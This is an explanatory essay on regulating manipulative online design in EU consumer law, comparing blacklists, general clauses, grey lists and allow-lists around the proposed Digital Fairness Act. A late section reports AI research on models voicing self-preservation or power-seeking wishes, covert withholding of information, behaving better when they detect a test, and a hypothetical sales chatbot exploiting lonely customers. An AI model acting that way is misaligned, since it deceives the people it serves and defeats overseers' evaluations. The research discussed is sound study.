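When a regulator keeps its reasoning secret, other companies have a harder time learning where the limits are. The Commission had not published its reasoning in the X case by January 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision. Fabbri sees little justification for the secrecy, since other researchers could have reproduced most of the findings from public sources.

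Finally, measuring an effect takes time, and the effect usually has to occur first. The European test partly avoids this because a likely effect is enough, and a company can test a design on a few people before showing it to everyone. But in both cases the authorities acted after millions of people had seen the design. Amazon could still return some of its customers' money years later, but a voter who trusted an impostor with a blue checkmark cannot change their vote after the election.

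## When do lists work, and what has to stand behind them?

An inspector can check whether a cookie banner has a preselected box just by loading the page. She doesn't have to work out what the average visitor would have done without the box, obtain the company's test results, or wait for someone to suffer harm. Those steps make rules about effects slow to enforce, and a list of banned techniques lets an authority skip them.

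### The case for naming techniques in advance

The decline of preselected boxes is the best evidence that a ban on a named design can work. The EU's Court of Justice ruled them out in 2019, and by 2024 the share of European cookie banners that used them had fallen from about half to about 1%. A preselected box is easy to see, and an empty box would serve any honest purpose just as well, so websites had little to argue about.

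A list also gives traders clear notice. A web designer can compare a page with a list of forbidden designs without hiring a lawyer, but if the law says only that she must not "manipulate" customers, she has to guess. Clear wording makes decisions more consistent, too. When Tran and colleagues labelled Californian websites, they agreed almost perfectly on whether opting out took more steps than opting in, but not much better than chance on whether the choices were confusing. Officials in 27 countries would probably disagree at least as often.

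Lists leave officials less discretion, which matters most when the persuasion is political. An official with the power to punish "manipulation" could use it against campaigns she dislikes. A ban on imitating a candidate's voice gives her much less room to do that.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) explained when it is worth specifying conduct in advance. Under a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, lawmakers settle what the law requires before people act. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a judge settles much of it afterwards. A blacklist is a set of rules, and a general clause is a standard. Rules cost more to write because someone has to investigate the conduct beforehand, but standards cost more to use because traders need advice and judges have to work out the answer in each case. Rules are therefore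 worth writing for conduct that comes up often, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varies widely.

Suppose researching and drafting a ban on one technique costs £1 million, and each case costs £50,000 under a general clause but only £2,000 under the ban. The ban saves £48,000 per case, so it pays for itself by the 21st case. These figures are invented, but a ban on false countdown clocks would easily pass this test because so many shops use them. A ban on what X did, selling a checkmark that used to mean verified identity, would fail it because hardly any other company could do the same thing.

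Circumvention can make a ban cost more than it saves. If firms switch to a new variant after every ban, and only ten cases of each variant arise before the next switch, the regulator spends £1 million each time to save £480,000. It would do better to bring those cases under the general clause. Cases may also become rare because firms have stopped hurrying their customers, which means the ban has succeeded. The regulator can't tell from the number of prosecutions alone whether firms have stopped or switched to a new variant.

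A list is therefore most useful against conduct that is common, doesn't change much and is easy to recognize. A list also works better when the banned techniques have no close substitutes, as in the heavy-tailed version of the toy model, or when it leaves few alternatives open, as comprehensive tobacco bans do.

### Whether deception law is enough

*The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), an American law review article, argues that bans on dark patterns catch both too much and too little, and that ordinary deception law is enough. A ban on all countdown clocks, for example, would forbid an honest clock on a sale that really ends at midnight, but permit a notice that ten people are viewing an item, which suggests scarcity even when the warehouse is full. Drafters could limit the ban to false clocks, but deception law already covers those.

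DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry association, made a similar argument before the EU proposed its latest consumer law. It said that existing law rests on principles that adapt to new practices, and that it already addresses false urgency, manipulative design and subscription traps. Its members have an interest in this conclusion because they would have to obey any new law, but the point that new rules would overlap with existing ones is fair.

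A listed ban that overlaps with deception law can still be useful, because the authority doesn't have to show that a fake countdown clock is likely to mislead people. Deception law may well be enough against lies, but it is much weaker against obstruction and nagging, which can work without misleading anyone.

### Three tiers of European consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 combines a list with broader rules, so an authority can try the cheapest test first.

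The authority first checks the blacklist, an annex of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. If a practice is listed, the authority does not have to consider its effect on consumers. If not, the authority asks whether the practice is misleading or aggressive. Misleading practices include false information, deceptive presentation and the omission of facts that people need. Aggressive practices involve harassment, coercion or undue influence. In either case, the practice must also be likely to change the average consumer's decision.

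The general clause covers whatever is left. It forbids a practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Each tier covers more practices than the one before, but proving a breach takes more argument.

Under this system, a shop that replaces a false countdown clock with the viewer notice moves from the first tier to the second. The authority then has to do more work, and the shop may gain some time, but misleading customers with the notice is still illegal.

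Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the law under which the European Commission fined X, has no blacklist, and its main prohibition is only 52 words long. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has five articles on unfairness, a set of definitions and a blacklist, and the Court of Justice has explained them in more than 70 judgments. Authorities applying the directive must consider the average consumer, but Article 25 doesn't specify what kind of user they should consider.

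Article 25 also applies only to online platforms, so it does not protect someone shopping on a retailer's own website. It excludes practices "covered by" the directive, without explaining what that means. If the directive covers every commercial practice, Article 25 does almost nothing for consumers. If it covers only the practices it forbids, Article 25 can still apply to manipulative practices that are fair under the directive, but it is hard to think of an example.

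The European Commission has viewed Article 25 more favourably, arguing in 2025 that the directive's principles were difficult to apply to complex, changing interfaces and that words such as "design" and "operate" might fit them better. That may be true of an endless feed. But broad wording becomes easier to apply as courts decide cases, and courts have had almost twenty years longer to interpret the directive.

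### How long it takes to update a list

Only the EU's legislators can add to the directive's blacklist, and the process is slow. For example, the European Commission published a notice in 2017 after complaints about companies selling products under the same brand in several EU countries but with different ingredients. In 2019 the EU amended the directive so that marketing such goods as identical could count as misleading, but it didn't add the practice to the blacklist. Member states had until the end of 2021, about four years after the notice, to put the change into national law.

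California closed the gap in its rules on opt-out receipts less than two years after researchers had recorded it. Other lists have taken far longer to update. The US Congress took 36 years to add asset purchases to the Clayton Act, and the World Health Organization took 35 to state that its code covered toddler milk. Web designers develop new techniques much faster than even California changed its rules, so the broader tiers have to cover those techniques until the list is updated.

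EU lawmakers can make a list faster to update by letting the European Commission amend it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this approach, which they had recommended in earlier work. Under the Digital Services Act, Parliament and the governments have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Officials must first identify the technique, consult national experts and draft the text, so an update would still take many months.

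Faster updates also weaken some of the advantages of a list. Traders get less warning, and officials gain some of the discretion that the list was supposed to limit. EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for the legislators, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) expects this rule to raise the question of whether the European Commission may create new outright bans.

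### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and companies would have to comply 12 months after it entered into force.

The proposal keeps the directive's three tiers and adds a chapter on digital fairness. Article 10 prohibits any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. This resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but also covers ordinary retailers' websites. A new blacklist of deceptive designs supplements the general ban, and the European Commission could extend or modify it by delegated act.

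Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported that the EU would blacklist ten designs. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups among them. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen's example of a shop that falsely says only five items are left. A ban on false low-stock claims would not cover the viewer notice, which is true and does not mention stock, but the general prohibition could.

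| Part of the proposal | Failure it mainly addresses | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist of deceptive designs | Non-compliance, because breaches are easier to prove | Designs that are not on it |
| General prohibition on deceptive or manipulative interfaces | Circumvention | Showing the likely effect in each case |
| Power to extend or modify the list | Circumvention, after a delay | Applies only to the digital rules |
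| Ban on undermining compliance | Circumvention | Applies only to the digital chapter |
| Central enforcement and larger fines | Non-compliance | Finding the breaches |

None of these parts would show whether a listed design was what influenced customers. The power to modify the list would let the European Commission correct a mistargeted ban, but only if someone had measured the design's effects.

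Article 29 contains the ban on circumvention, which Sibony and colleagues summarize as an outright ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital chapter. Courts would have to decide how far this ban extends. A shop that replaces a false low-stock claim with the viewer notice has arguably complied with the ban on false claims, even though it still hurries people in another way.

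Article 29 may matter more where the law requires companies to provide something. For example, the proposal would require services to let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive use, such as endless scrolling and autoplay. A company might provide the switch but make the app slow and awkward for anyone who used it. Article 29 seems designed to address this kind of conduct, which provides what the law requires but defeats its purpose.

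Some members of the European Parliament think the switch is the wrong approach. Ströbele Romero reports that Katarina Barley wants addictive features off by default, while Kim van Sparrentak expects the choice to become another cookie banner. Virkkunen replied that many adults like some of these features, such as the streaks that reward daily practice in language apps. Europe's experience with cookie banners supports van Sparrentak's prediction, since companies that had to offer a choice often made one answer more prominent.

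The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a decision. An authority could therefore apply the changed-decision test to someone who keeps scrolling, even if she never buys anything. It would still have to estimate when she would otherwise have stopped.

Sibony and colleagues object that the European Commission could update only the digital rules. They want it to be able to update the whole blacklist, so that it could ban a new trick in physical shops without waiting for legislation. Article 29 also leaves the older parts of the list unprotected, although the general clause would still apply.

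The proposal relies on stronger enforcement to deal with non-compliance. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the European Commission could itself investigate widespread infringements across the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, which is one reason for replacing the directive with a regulation. In *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert reactions, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) see the proposal as an important adaptation to digital markets, provided that authorities enforce it consistently. Larger fines will not help much if national authorities still lack the staff to check thousands of small shops.

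### Other ways to combine lists and principles

Consumer and digital rights groups mostly asked for both lists and principles. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, published by the European consumer organization BEUC the day before the proposal, called for "clear redlines". *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, recommended a general duty of fairness and a list of banned tactics.

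DSA Observatory (2026) proposed strengthening the general clause by redefining professional diligence for digital services, so that a company would breach it by exploiting users' vulnerability online or its information advantage over them. This could apply to the furniture retailer whose software learns that lonely customers buy more after a long chat, even though every message is true and no list describes the technique. An authority would still have to decide when using ordinary knowledge of customers becomes exploitation.

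A grey list could also be a middle option between a ban and a general clause. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* proposes a list of borderline tactics that the law would presume unfair unless proven otherwise. For example, a shop could keep a message about how many people are viewing an item if it could show that the message helped customers rather than misled them.

One of the main problems with rules about effects is that companies hold the evidence. A grey list would address this by giving a shop that wanted to keep its message a reason to test it and disclose the results. The list would also avoid banning honest uses of a technique outright. However, large firms can afford such tests more easily than small ones, and a firm could run several and submit only the most flattering, so the authority would need to see all of them.

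### Teaching AI models rules or reasons

AI developers face a similar choice when they train a model. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu and colleagues (2023) compared detailed principles with a single general one. In their method, an AI model judges answers against written principles, and its judgments replace human ratings in training.

Kundu and colleagues wanted to stop models from expressing troubling wishes, such as a desire for power or self-preservation. Principles aimed at those particular traits worked. One general principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity, also worked, at least with the largest models they tried. Those models stopped expressing an interest in power even though the principle did not mention it. More detailed principles still gave better control over specific harms, so the researchers concluded that both kinds were useful.

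These were early chatbots, and the researchers mainly tested the models' statements about themselves. A model that expresses no desire for power may still pressure a customer if its training rewards sales.

Later, in *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan and colleagues (2024) taught OpenAI's models the text of the company's safety policies and trained them to consider the relevant parts before answering. The models became better at resisting attempts to trick them and refused fewer harmless requests. The training carried over to kinds of prompts it had not included.

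Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, used the same approach against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from a user. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognized that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary use.

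Both studies show that a model can learn to apply a written policy to new cases, which is more than a legal blacklist can do by itself. But because the policies contained specific rules as well as explanations, neither study isolates the effect of giving reasons, and the model might have done as well with a list alone.

Anthropic worries that narrow rules can teach a model the wrong general lesson. Its constitution for Claude gives the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when that doesn't help. The model might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The prediction is plausible, but the example is not experimental evidence.

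Some evidence favours specific rules. In Gomez's programming experiment, a policy that named the forbidden acts reduced cheating more than a one-line instruction not to cheat, although that study used prompts rather than training.

A fairer test would teach one copy of a model a list of forbidden techniques and teach another copy why those techniques are wrong, using the same number of examples for each. Researchers would then reward both copies for selling the same products and look for manipulation that neither the list nor the examples had mentioned. If the copy that learned the reasons manipulated fewer people, that would be good evidence for teaching reasons.

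Even then, developers would have reason to keep a list. They can check whether a model has invented a deadline more quickly than whether it has respected a customer's ability to decide. A general principle also makes it easier than a list does for a model to justify making an exception for a particular customer.

### Allow-lists and their cost

An allow-list, like the whitelist Arbital recommends for AI systems, permits only the conduct it names, so a persuader cannot lawfully switch to an unlisted technique.

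The EU uses an allow-list for health claims on food, so a company may advertise a health benefit only if the claim is authorized. In 2012 the European Commission approved 222 claims from about 44,000 submissions, many of which overlapped. A company with a new claim has to support it with evidence before using it, whereas under a blacklist it could use the claim until someone objected.

Companies can still search the list for a claim that suits them. A yogurt maker with no approved claim for its bacteria can add vitamin D, which has an approved claim about the immune system, and use that claim in its advertising. The claim is true and authorized, but customers may credit the bacteria with the benefit.

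Officials can examine health claims one at a time because the claims are short and repetitive. Conversation is too varied for that. A vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones for anyone to approve. A chatbot limited to approved sentences could not answer unexpected questions, which would make it much less useful.

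A chatbot limited to approved replies could still manipulate customers through its choice of replies and their order. Suppose a bank's chatbot has 200 approved replies, all of them honest. Over ten turns, there are about 10²³ possible sequences. Software could search for the sequence most likely to sell a loan, and learn which customers to reassure and which to hurry. A regulator who had read all 200 replies would not know how the chatbot combined them.

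It is more practical to limit what a chatbot can do and what information it can use. A retailer might permit its chatbot to describe products, quote prices and take orders, but not offer credit. It might also let the software that selects replies use a customer's stated budget and requirements, but not her mood or how long she has been talking. These limits would make loneliness harder to exploit while leaving most of the conversation open. The chatbot could still exploit it, because a customer's stated requirements can reveal that she lives alone.
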